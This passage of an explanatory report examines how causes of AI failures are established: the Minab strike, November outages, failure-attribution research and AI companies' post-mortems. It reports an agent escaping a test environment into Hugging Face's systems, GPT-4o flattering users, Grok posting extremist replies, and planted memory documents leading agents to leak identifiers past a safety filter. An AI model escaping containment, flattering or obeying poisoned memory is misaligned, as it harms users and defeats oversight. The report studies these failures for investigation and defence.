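| Microsoft, 12 November | A bug introduced in July, combined with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity; no connection with a cyberattack or AI agents | Who or what wrote the faulty code |
| US flights, 13 November | Two incompatible types of router; a switch from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse and messages flooded the network | Why nobody found the incompatibility earlier |
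| Chase, 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems; an FBI official traced it to a software release that day | What the release was for, and who or what wrote it |

When the FAA first explained the flight stoppage, it said a flood of data had destabilised old equipment at 17 of its 22 en route control centres and that it was still investigating why. By 15 November officials had linked the flood to work by L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Who is L3Harris?* that a router had begun sending out connection requests while the company was replacing copper wire with fibre. But the transportation secretary said investigators were still trying to understand the cause.

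L3Harris gave the fuller account in the table on 30 November. It said it had taken steps to prevent a recurrence and had asked the router manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The two accounts are technically consistent but differ in emphasis. In the first, the flood began during the contractor's upgrade. In the second, the upgrade aggravated an incompatibility between two kinds of equipment, and the lasting repair depends on another company.

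L3Harris has an obvious interest in that second version, which it released the day before the FAA's administrator was due to testify in Congress. Norman-Diamond's (2026) headline, *FAA contractor confirms cause of nationwide ground stop*, presented the cause as settled. But an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry had told the Washington Post that investigators had not yet reached a final conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

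Mullin's theory doesn't appear to have affected this investigation. Officials were already discussing the router the day before he spoke, and L3Harris was still blaming routers two weeks later. The theory did add to public speculation, which other officials then tried to calm. On 18 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no proof that the outages were connected and no sign of a cyberattack. Intelligence chief Jay Clayton later said much the same.

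### Was hurried patching to blame?

By then another explanation for the outages was circulating. AI tools can find security flaws very quickly, so companies and government agencies are rushing to fix their systems before someone exploits them, and hasty fixes can break things. Senator Mark Warner, of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that this put "tremendous strain" on systems built for a slower pace of change, and that the evidence so far pointed to legitimate security work (eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026)). On this view, AI contributed indirectly, through people's decisions about how fast to make repairs.

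The explanation fits these three outages poorly, though it is plausible in general. Replacing copper with fibre is a long-planned equipment upgrade, and L3Harris had finished more than 70% of it. Microsoft's bug dated from July, and the company did not say that a security repair had caused it. Chase's software release could have been a security repair, but neither the bank nor the FBI official said so. Walker (2026) wrote in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that most of the outages had been attributed to software patching, but none of the explanations she listed from Chase, United Airlines, the FAA and Microsoft mentioned a patch.

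The patching theory may be right about other failures, and future investigations could support it for Chase or Microsoft. It is more careful than Mullin's theory, but for now it also goes further than the published evidence on these three failures. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer whom Walker interviewed, thought the outages were ordinary cascading failures, in which one overloaded part pushes its work onto others until they fail too. She compared this to a broken traffic light that gradually blocks the surrounding streets, and said it had nothing to do with AI writing code.

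There may not have been an unusual wave of outages. The monitoring service Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But over the preceding 30 days it counted three major outages, fewer than the typical five. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people see patterns whether or not they exist. Anyone who assumes the outages had a common cause will find it easy to blame AI, because most large organisations now use it somewhere.

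### When people and software both contribute

In the reported account of the Minab strike, people and AI both contributed. People left an old label in a database, Maven recommended the site, and people approved it without finding the mistake. Asking whether the cause was "AI or human" obscures this, because evidence against one then seems to clear the other. Maven would presumably not have recommended a school if the label had been correct, and the strike might also have been avoided if a reviewer had compared recent satellite images with old ones.

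Maven's part is harder to judge. If the site was already on a list drawn up years earlier, as the former defense official expected, the military might have bombed it without Maven. But the software could still have made reviewers less likely to catch the error, by moving the site up the list, shortening the time for checks, or giving them false confidence. Accident investigators would then call it a contributing factor, even if it was not a cause.

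An inquiry into a single strike can easily miss a contribution of this kind. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten sites on a list of 1,000 have outdated labels. Reviewers who spend hours on the list catch nine of them. Reviewers who receive the same list from software within minutes, and trust it, catch only five, so the software has added four wrongful strikes. An investigator who examines any of the five remaining errors will find an old label that a person failed to notice, and could reasonably call it human error. Investigators can see the software's effect only by comparing the two catch rates.

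The unpublished Minab review could establish when the site entered the target list, whether Maven changed its priority, how long each reviewer spent on it, and whether the reviewers could see how old the data was. It could also test whether Maven would have recommended the site if its label had been up to date. Investigators of AI failures often lack the records for such tests, but the military may have them.

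Officials' assurances about human control do not answer these questions. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said on 11 March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. Both statements concern who had the authority to decide, which matters a great deal for blame. They do not establish how much the software had shaped the options before that person decided. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever produced it.

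### Why people settle on one culprit

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offers one explanation in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from histories of accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which show that the pattern recurs but not how common it is.

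The idea fits some of the people involved in Minab better than others, and saying that humans were to blame obscures those differences. An officer who had minutes to approve a long list of recommendations had little real control, and blaming that officer alone would protect those who designed the process. Analysts responsible for keeping a target's record up to date had much more control over its accuracy. Senior commanders who reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency" had more still.

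Experiments on blame support part of Elish's argument. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. If people judge other joint failures in the same way, a report that finds human error will tend to draw attention away from a software fault, even when the report describes both.

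This seems to conflict with the rush to blame AI in March and November, but Awad and colleagues told their participants exactly what the person and the machine had each done wrong. The public knew almost nothing about what either had done in the first days after Minab or the outages. People may therefore suspect AI too much before the facts are known and blame it too little once someone has found a human mistake. The changing explanations of the Minab strike fit that pattern, but that is only one case, and the experiment used hypothetical cases involving cars.

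People's interests also influence whom or what they blame. Blaming Iran spared the US military, blaming Claude suited opponents of military AI, and clearing AI suited the companies that sell it. Several groups therefore had reasons to prefer an account with one culprit, though this doesn't show that any particular speaker was insincere. Nobody involved had much to gain from saying that the military's records, software and reviewers had all failed.

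## Why is the cause of an AI failure hard to establish?

The Minab inquiry had to weigh an old database label, a software recommendation and the people who approved it. In many AI failures, several components similarly shape each output, and much of the evidence that would separate their effects disappears or belongs to another company. Even a complete record shows only what happened, whereas a claim about the cause also depends on what would have happened if something had been different. Engineers can sometimes test this by rerunning the failure, but such tests are easy to get wrong.

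### How one harmful output comes about

Suppose a company's AI assistant emails customers' account numbers to an outside supplier after an employee asks it to send the supplier "whatever they need". The software around the model had combined this vague request with the company's standing instructions, documents retrieved from the company's files, and notes the assistant had saved in earlier sessions, and given the resulting text to the model. Any of these could have led the assistant to include the account numbers.

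What the model did with the text depended on its training and on which version the provider was running that day. It then used tools, such as a database search that may have returned more data than the task required. The company's permission settings either let the email go out automatically or required an employee to approve it. An employee with a hundred such requests might have approved this one without reading it.

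Many failures that appear to come from the model start elsewhere in the system, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), which reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs by AI agents (systems that take a series of actions to complete a task) and set aside 12 of them because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

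Some companies now sort failures by cause before they retrain a model. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery business. If a failure comes from the agent's instructions, tools or surrounding software, staff fix that part instead of retraining the model. They also judge each conversation by the policy in force at the time, because a refund that was correct one month can break the rules the next.

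The fault may also occur long before the visible harm. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an agent can make a bad decision early and continue for many steps before anything looks wrong. Stored memory can extend that delay to weeks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes how outside text can pass into a prompt, then into memory, and later into the instructions for a tool. The text may have been harmless when it was written, so investigators have to find the point where the system began treating it as an instruction.

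### Who can see the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access, which largely determine what an investigator can conclude.

| Access | Typical investigator | What they can collect | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | The company that built the model | The model's parameters, training data and configuration, as well as logs | Whether the behaviour probably came from the model's training |
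| Grey box | A company that uses someone else's model | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents, records of tool use, settings | How the failure probably unfolded, but not what happened inside the model |
| Black box | An outside regulator | Inputs, outputs and their timing | That the system behaves harmfully, but usually not why |

In a hypothetical case of an assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, the model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The financial firm finds that a suspicious document in its files does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its checks ran as configured. The regulator builds a substitute model that imitates the assistant and finds a consistent pattern of harm, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its inputs. The three findings are compatible, but readers who each saw only one might disagree about who was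 responsible.

White-box access does not settle every case. Methods for linking a large model's behaviour to particular training examples are approximate, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications, not proof. Their list of possible causes covers attacks, gradual changes in the model's behaviour, and harmful outputs from a system that is working as designed, but nothing about the workplace. An investigator who used it as a checklist could overlook the employee with a hundred emails to approve.

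### What disappears first

The first evidence to be lost is the model's temporary working data, which is held on the processor and often disappears before the next request. The text assembled for the model and the messages between the model and its tools are usually lost next, unless someone records them. Logs last longer if the company keeps them. Document stores survive, but their contents change as people add and remove files. The trained model and its training data last longest and often explain the most about a failure, but the provider usually keeps them. The organisation that first notices the harm therefore often has the least access to the evidence that could explain it.

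Even investigators who save everything they can may be unable to reproduce the failure. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Suppose the assistant leaks account numbers in 5% of runs. An engineer who repeats the request 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no leak, and would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. AECL's engineers were falsely reassured when they could not reproduce the Therac-25 overdoses, and a company that reruns a prompt only a few times could be too.

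The provider may also have updated or retired the model since the incident without telling anyone. In the hypothetical case, the regulator saves transcripts and the reported version numbers, then learns that the model has changed. If a rerun doesn't reproduce the failure, the investigator can't tell whether the failure is rare, the provider has fixed it, or the investigator's theory is wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each output to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it.

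### Can software find the cause in a log?

Logs can be too long for people to read in full. In 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and found evidence in each pass that they had missed before. Researchers therefore want to automate this analysis.

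Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first widely used test of failure attribution. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents share a task. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

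The researchers then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same answers. The models named the responsible agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when they read the whole log at once, but this method found the decisive step only about 9% of the time. They found the step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when they read the log one step at a time. Random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, so the best result for the step was barely better than chance. In the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, the success rate for finding the step fell almost to zero.

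The methods did better across many failures than on single ones. In one system, all three correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often. This helps a developer who wants to know what to improve, but not someone investigating a particular incident.

The experts' labels have a weakness too. They came from reading the logs, and nobody corrected the supposed mistake and reran the system to see whether it would succeed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader of a finished log cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Choosing the earliest mistake is also a convention, and a later check that should have caught that mistake may be just as important and easier to repair.

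A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids the problem of uncertain labels. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know what caused each failure (*ReCast*, 2026). But each failure has only one inserted cause, so the collection is a poor guide to incidents in which several things went wrong together.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes how other researchers train specialised tools on labelled failures, deliberately damaged runs or successful runs. General-purpose models have improved since GPT-4o, but their diagnoses were still unreliable when Raj and colleagues tested them. On five sets of failures, the first answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.09 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The five sets use different measures, so these scores can't be compared directly with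 the 2025 results. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### Poisoned memory that looked like a faulty model

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) set up an experiment in which the most obvious cause of a failure was not the real one. Three AI agents wrote reports using a shared store of documents. The researchers planted a document that looked like an ordinary company policy, and it led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited. A safety filter trained to detect this kind of attack never flagged it.

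The researchers then applied the three methods from Zhang and colleagues to 64 of these failures. Their abstract says that the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64, but only one method did this, the one that repeatedly halves the log to locate the mistake. The method that reads the whole log gave the correct answer for 32 failures and identified the model as the cause of the other 32. The method that reads the log step by step returned "ambiguous" every time.

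Misidentifying the cause could be expensive. The paper opens with a hypothetical company that retrains its model after a planted document causes a leak. The leak stops and then returns, and the company retrains again without removing the document. Microsoft has found real attacks of this kind, by 31 companies that planted text in the memories of AI assistants. The paper later counts those 31 companies as victims of the retraining loop, although it earlier described them as the ones planting the text.

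Ahad and colleagues also prove that a faulty model with a clean memory could produce the same logs as a sound model with a poisoned one, so an investigator who examines only the model cannot tell the two apart. An investigator with access to the document store can learn more. For 59 of 65 planted documents, the agent cited the document as its authority in its written reasoning, which would have been a strong lead for anyone who asked where the document came from.

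In their own test, the researchers removed documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the system. They found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and made no false accusations in 14 cases without an attack.

### Replaying the failure

That test is a form of replay, in which investigators run a failed case again and change one component at a time. In the email example, suppose the company suspects two possible causes, a planted document containing a request for account numbers and a model update that the provider released the week before. Engineers replay the case 20 times under each of four conditions. The table shows five possible sets of results, all invented, as the number of leaks in 20 runs under each condition.

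| Conclusion | Nothing changed | Document removed | Old model restored | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document caused the leak | 18 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| The leak needed both | 18 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either was enough | 18 | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| Unknown: the cause lies elsewhere | 18 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Unknown: the leak is too rare to test | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the leak needed both the document and the update, neither is the whole cause. The old model ignored the document, and the new model did not leak without it. A first statement about the cause could do particular harm here. If the chief executive has blamed hackers, engineers will probably remove the document first, see the leak stop, and report that the test confirmed the theory. If the chief executive has blamed the provider, they will restore the old model first and confirm that theory just as easily. Both tests are sound, but engineers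 who stop after one will miss the other part of the cause.

If either of two causes was enough to produce the failure, removing one at a time will wrongly rule out both, because the other still produces it. Something similar happened in three of the cases that Ahad and colleagues could not solve. One model kept including patient identifiers after they had removed the planted document, apparently because it had picked up the identifiers from clinical language in earlier reports.

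The last row shows why investigators need to be able to answer "unknown". Restoring the old model seems to have stopped the leak, but if the leak occurs in 10% of runs whatever the engineers change, 20 runs in a row will be clean 12% of the time. The engineers could run the test hundreds more times, but testing every combination of settings quickly becomes impractical, because eight components with two settings each have 256 combinations.

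A replay is also misleading if it does not restore the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this with a simulated system whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They saved the system at 24 points and restored five copies from each. The copies from each point always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one. The saved files did not include the system's place in its sequence of random numbers. When they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

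Replays that agree with each other may therefore still differ from the incident, so engineers also need to compare an unaltered replay with the original run. Checking only the final score would have missed the problem, because it was the same every time. The experiment did not use an AI model, so nobody knows how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several existing replay methods for AI agents, but none that reported how closely its replays matched the original run.

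Changing only what the agent reads can put it in a situation that could never have arisen. If an agent has deleted a file, erasing the deletion from its history does not bring the file back, so engineers need to restart from a point before the deletion. Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model, though engineers can still compare failure rates over many runs. They also cannot replay the employee's decision to approve the email, because the employee now knows what happened.

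### Do AI investigators escape early framing?

The evidence so far gives little support for the idea that AI models are more open-minded investigators than people, even though they have no careers to protect and can read long logs without getting tired. Raj and colleagues found that models often gave a plausible diagnosis before they had read much of the relevant evidence.

Researchers gave each model a failed run and let it open any files it wanted. After its first diagnosis, they continued the session in two versions, each with three more rounds. In one, they repeatedly told the model to reconsider and recheck its answer. In the other, they told it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined. The table shows scores for the longest logs and the two shortest sets, with typical lengths in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

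| Failures tested | Typical length | Model | First answer | Told to reconsider | Told to search further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 | Opus 4.8 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 | GPT-5.5 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Who&When | 2,400 | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
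| Who&When | 2,400 | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

On the longest logs, searching further helped both models, though GPT-5.5 gained just as much from being told to reconsider. On short logs, where the models had already seen nearly everything, extra rounds mostly made the answers worse. Telling an investigator to doubt a diagnosis is useful only if there is more evidence to find. MegaRCA-Mix has only 50 cases, so a few different answers could noticeably change its scores.

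Some of the 50 failures came from defects in the test itself, such as a grading program that did not match the instructions. Opus 4.8 at first recognised only 5% of these. After one prompt to keep searching, it recognised 50%, still without any false alarms. It had apparently looked for the fault in the agent without checking the test, much as the Therac-25 investigators examined only the hardware.

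Using more diagnoses did not improve the score. On another set of long logs, Opus 4.8 scored 0.482 with a single diagnosis, but 0.430 when the researchers took a majority vote among four diagnoses. A panel of four different models scored 0.431.

These results show that the models stopped reading too soon, which is not quite the same as sticking to a theory. Raj and colleagues cite *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) for the idea that models settle early. In that experiment, a model answered 100 general-knowledge questions ten times each and did not diagnose failures. When the model's internal states were similar across runs by the fourth step, the runs also tended to be more alike in length. But this was partly because those runs had found the same evidence, and confidently wrong answers looked as settled as correct ones. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that their measure cannot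 show that a model committed prematurely.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran 48,000 simulated investigations of faults in two cloud software systems, using six models that anyone can download. The best model included the correct fault among its top three guesses in 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other. The researchers identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure, including fixing on one hypothesis and not revising a claim after contrary evidence. According to Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, these two failures were among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis. This is only a correlation, since a difficult case could produce both the fixation and the error.

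Seegers and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when someone suggests a cause. They investigated faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where the person reporting a problem sometimes adds a theory. In early trials, a single AI agent tended to fixate on that theory, so the researchers built a system of several AI analysts and showed the theory to only one. In 10 of 12 past incidents, the system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file, compared with 8 of 12 for a single agent that used the same model and tools.

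Two of those incidents illustrate the trade-off. In one, the single agent followed a misleading theory. In another, only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory produced a fully correct explanation, so discarding the theory would have meant missing that explanation. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the suggestion, because the two systems differed in several other ways and there were only 12 incidents. Neither this study nor the one by Riddell and colleagues tested the same model on the same incident with and without a suggested cause.

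Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a controlled experiment on mathematics and logic problems, in which Chen and colleagues placed identical false claims either in a model's own earlier reasoning or in a message from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. This resembles the finding that people who name a suspect themselves then favour evidence against that suspect. If the same holds for investigations, a model might question a company's theory fairly readily at first, but become much less likely to correct it after repeating it in its own reasoning.

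## How do AI companies' first explanations compare with their post-mortems?

A company usually has to tell its users something about an AI failure before it finishes the tests that could establish the cause. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the post-mortem usually added causes to the first explanation and seldom overturned it. The clearest reversal came at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose engineers at first suspected an attack. That theory probably slowed the repair, though nobody can say by how much.

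### What a post-mortem contains

A post-mortem is an organisation's written account of an incident. Software companies normally include a timeline, an estimate of who was affected, the fault that set off the failure, the conditions that let it spread, and a list of repairs. Many write one after every serious failure but publish only a few.

Engineers at companies such as Etsy and Google popularised the "blameless" post-mortem in the 2010s, in which investigators assume that the people involved acted sensibly on what they knew at the time. Investigators still record that an engineer ran the wrong command, but they also ask why it looked right and why nothing stopped it. They avoid blame because people who expect punishment tend to hide details that others need. A company can treat its staff this way and still accept responsibility as an organisation.

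AI companies publish post-mortems for only some failures, and they have a stake in how those failures are explained. A company is more likely to publish when many customers noticed the failure and its engineers have found something they can fix. It also chooses which measurements, messages and abandoned theories to include. The cases below therefore can't show how often first explanations are wrong. The table gives the dates for the four cases with the fullest public record.

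| Failure | Began | First explanation | Main repair | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 28–29 April | 2 May |
| Bugs in Claude models | 5 August 2025 | 9 September for two of the bugs | 4–12 September | 17 September |
| Cloudflare outage | 18 November 2025, about 11:20 UTC | Within hours, inside the company | 14:30 UTC | The same day |
| Decline of Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Early April | 7, 10 and 20 April | 23 April |

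### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the day after the rollback began, gave as the main reason that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that rewarded the model during training for responses that earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the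 main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The second account also disclosed, as the first had not, that managers launched the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The standard tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the model, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI now called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

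The first explanation can't have delayed the rollback, which was already under way. It could have affected the longer-term repair, because a company that blames its training signals will mainly adjust those signals. The company did promise more testing before release in its first post, and in its second it went further by making problems with a model's behaviour grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI was also less certain about the cause in the longer account. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, a test that could separate their effects. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage post-mortem. He was right that the second gave far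 more detail about how OpenAI trains and releases models, but most of that detail is not evidence about which change caused the problem.

### Three bugs in Claude

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers in August 2025. On 9 September the company posted an update, *Model output quality* (2025), on its status page. Anthropic said it had fixed two bugs, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Sonnet 4 for about a month, and was still looking into reports about another model, Opus 4.1. It added that it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand.

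InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the post-mortem of 17 September, which described three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another was a configuration mistake that corrupted text as the model generated it. The third was in a compiler, software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip.

Anthropic reported two bugs on 9 September and three in its post-mortem, but it may already have known about the third. According to *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), an earlier notice had reported a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, and that length fits the post-mortem's dates for the corrupted text in those models. The post-mortem mostly explained how the bugs worked and how many people they affected.

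The problem was larger than the first account implied. The routing bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic estimated that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The first account's phrase "a small percentage" may still have been accurate over the whole month, because a fault that affects few requests can reach many users. If each request had a 1% chance of going wrong, about 30% of people who sent 36 requests would encounter the fault at least once.

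Most of the delay came before Anthropic had announced any cause. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. In passages quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, the company explained that its tests missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The September notice left the investigation open, and there is no sign that it slowed the work.

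In that notice, Anthropic was firmest in denying that it lowers quality to cope with demand. The company could reasonably be sure of this before it understood every bug, because it knows its own policies, but outsiders have to take its word for it. They could check more of the technical account. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, noticed that the published test for the compiler bug only printed results for a person to read, so it would not catch the bug automatically if it returned.

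### The attack that wasn't

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large part of the web. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a bot, and the model needs a file that lists the traits, or features, it uses. On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds this file began to return duplicate entries. The file grew past a fixed limit of 200 features. The software that routes traffic crashed when it tried to load the file, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers saw error pages.

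Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) is unusually open about its engineers' first theory, that someone was flooding the network with traffic. The theory was sensible because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is odd for an internal fault. This happened because a new file went out every five minutes, but only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down at the same time by coincidence, and staff had a recent series of large attacks in mind.

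From 11:32 to 13:05 the team investigated high traffic and errors in a storage service, and tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. They were not confident that the bot file was responsible until 13:37. They stopped distributing it at 14:24, then replaced it with an older version, and service recovered.

Cloudflare staff probably spent some of those first two hours on the attack theory, since the company admits that the status page misled them. But the timeline doesn't show when they abandoned the theory, or which measures they would have skipped without it. At least one clue pointed to another cause. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, observed errors typical of servers that fail to process requests, not of a broken connection. An attack can also overload servers, so these errors alone would not have ruled one out.

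Cloudflare's post-mortem is a good example of blameless writing because it names no engineer. Cloudflare explains that the query had always relied on only one database being visible, and promises to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input. However, its description of the file's growth doesn't match its figures. The model normally used about 60 features, and Cloudflare writes in one place that the file doubled and in another that the rows more than doubled. Doubling would give only about 120 features, so the count must have more than tripled to pass 200.

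### Claude Code in 2026

The most comparable post-mortem from 2026 concerns Claude Code. Users complained in March and April that it had become forgetful and careless. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied to one user's detailed analysis. He said that one suspected change only hid Claude's reasoning from the screen, but that two others could have reduced how much it reasoned. Since February the model had set how long it reasoned, and since early March the default effort had been medium. Cherny called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users and told the rest how to raise it.

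In another reply, after reading five transcripts from a user, Cherny ruled out the effort setting because those sessions already used high effort. He suspected that the model was allocating too little reasoning to certain turns, and he suggested a workaround while his colleagues investigated.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, gave three causes. The first was the medium setting, which the company now called "the wrong tradeoff". The second was a bug introduced on 26 March. Engineers had meant the software to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so on every turn from then on. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

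The third cause was an instruction added on 16 April that limited Claude to 25 words between actions. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and repeating its tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

When Cherny first replied, there were two causes, and he correctly identified one of them. A partial explanation like this makes the remaining cause harder to notice, because acting on the explanation helps. One person in the same discussion reported no more terrible sessions after setting the effort to maximum. But a higher setting would not have stopped the bug from deleting Claude's reasoning, and users who improved their results that way had less reason to keep complaining.

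Anthropic's early view of the problem delayed one repair. For about a month, it treated the medium setting as right for most people and tried to make the choice of setting more visible with start-up notices and a new menu. Most users kept the default, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. There is no comparable evidence that the early view delayed the fix for the deletion bug. Anthropic wrote that this bug took more than a week to find because long-idle sessions are rare and two unrelated changes hid it from staff. Cherny had suspected the model's freedom to decide how long to think, but this is not among the three causes, and Anthropic did not explain whether it had ruled it out.

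Many users were not reassured. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some felt "gaslit" by early messages implying that users were largely to blame, and that many suspected the company of saving scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but attributed the decline to the faults in its post-mortem. Lower effort both speeds up responses and uses less computing power, so we can't tell from the change alone which reason mattered more.

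### xAI and the "unauthorized modification"

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The following night xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on the 14th, Gizmodo reports. The company described its investigation as thorough, according to IT-Online, and promised to publish Grok's instructions for public review. It did not say who made the change.

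The cause was the changed instruction, and calling the change "unauthorized" adds a judgement about blame. Only xAI could know whether the person had permission, and the label does not explain how one person could alter a product that so many people used. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. If that explanation was right, whatever xAI repaired in February did not prevent a second such change three months later.

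In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Musk first said it had been too compliant with users' requests. At the end of that week xAI apologised and blamed an update containing "deprecated code", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said the code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. It said the fault was separate from the underlying language model, and quoted one of the instructions Grok had received by mistake, which was not to fear offending politically correct people.

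Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that a few days before the posts, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This deliberate change closely resembled the one that xAI called unintended. xAI published no test with each instruction removed, so outsiders can't tell how much either contributed to the failure. They could at least compare the two instructions, because xAI was publishing them by then. The public record doesn't show whether any of xAI's explanations delayed a repair.

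### Was it the user or the agent at Amazon?

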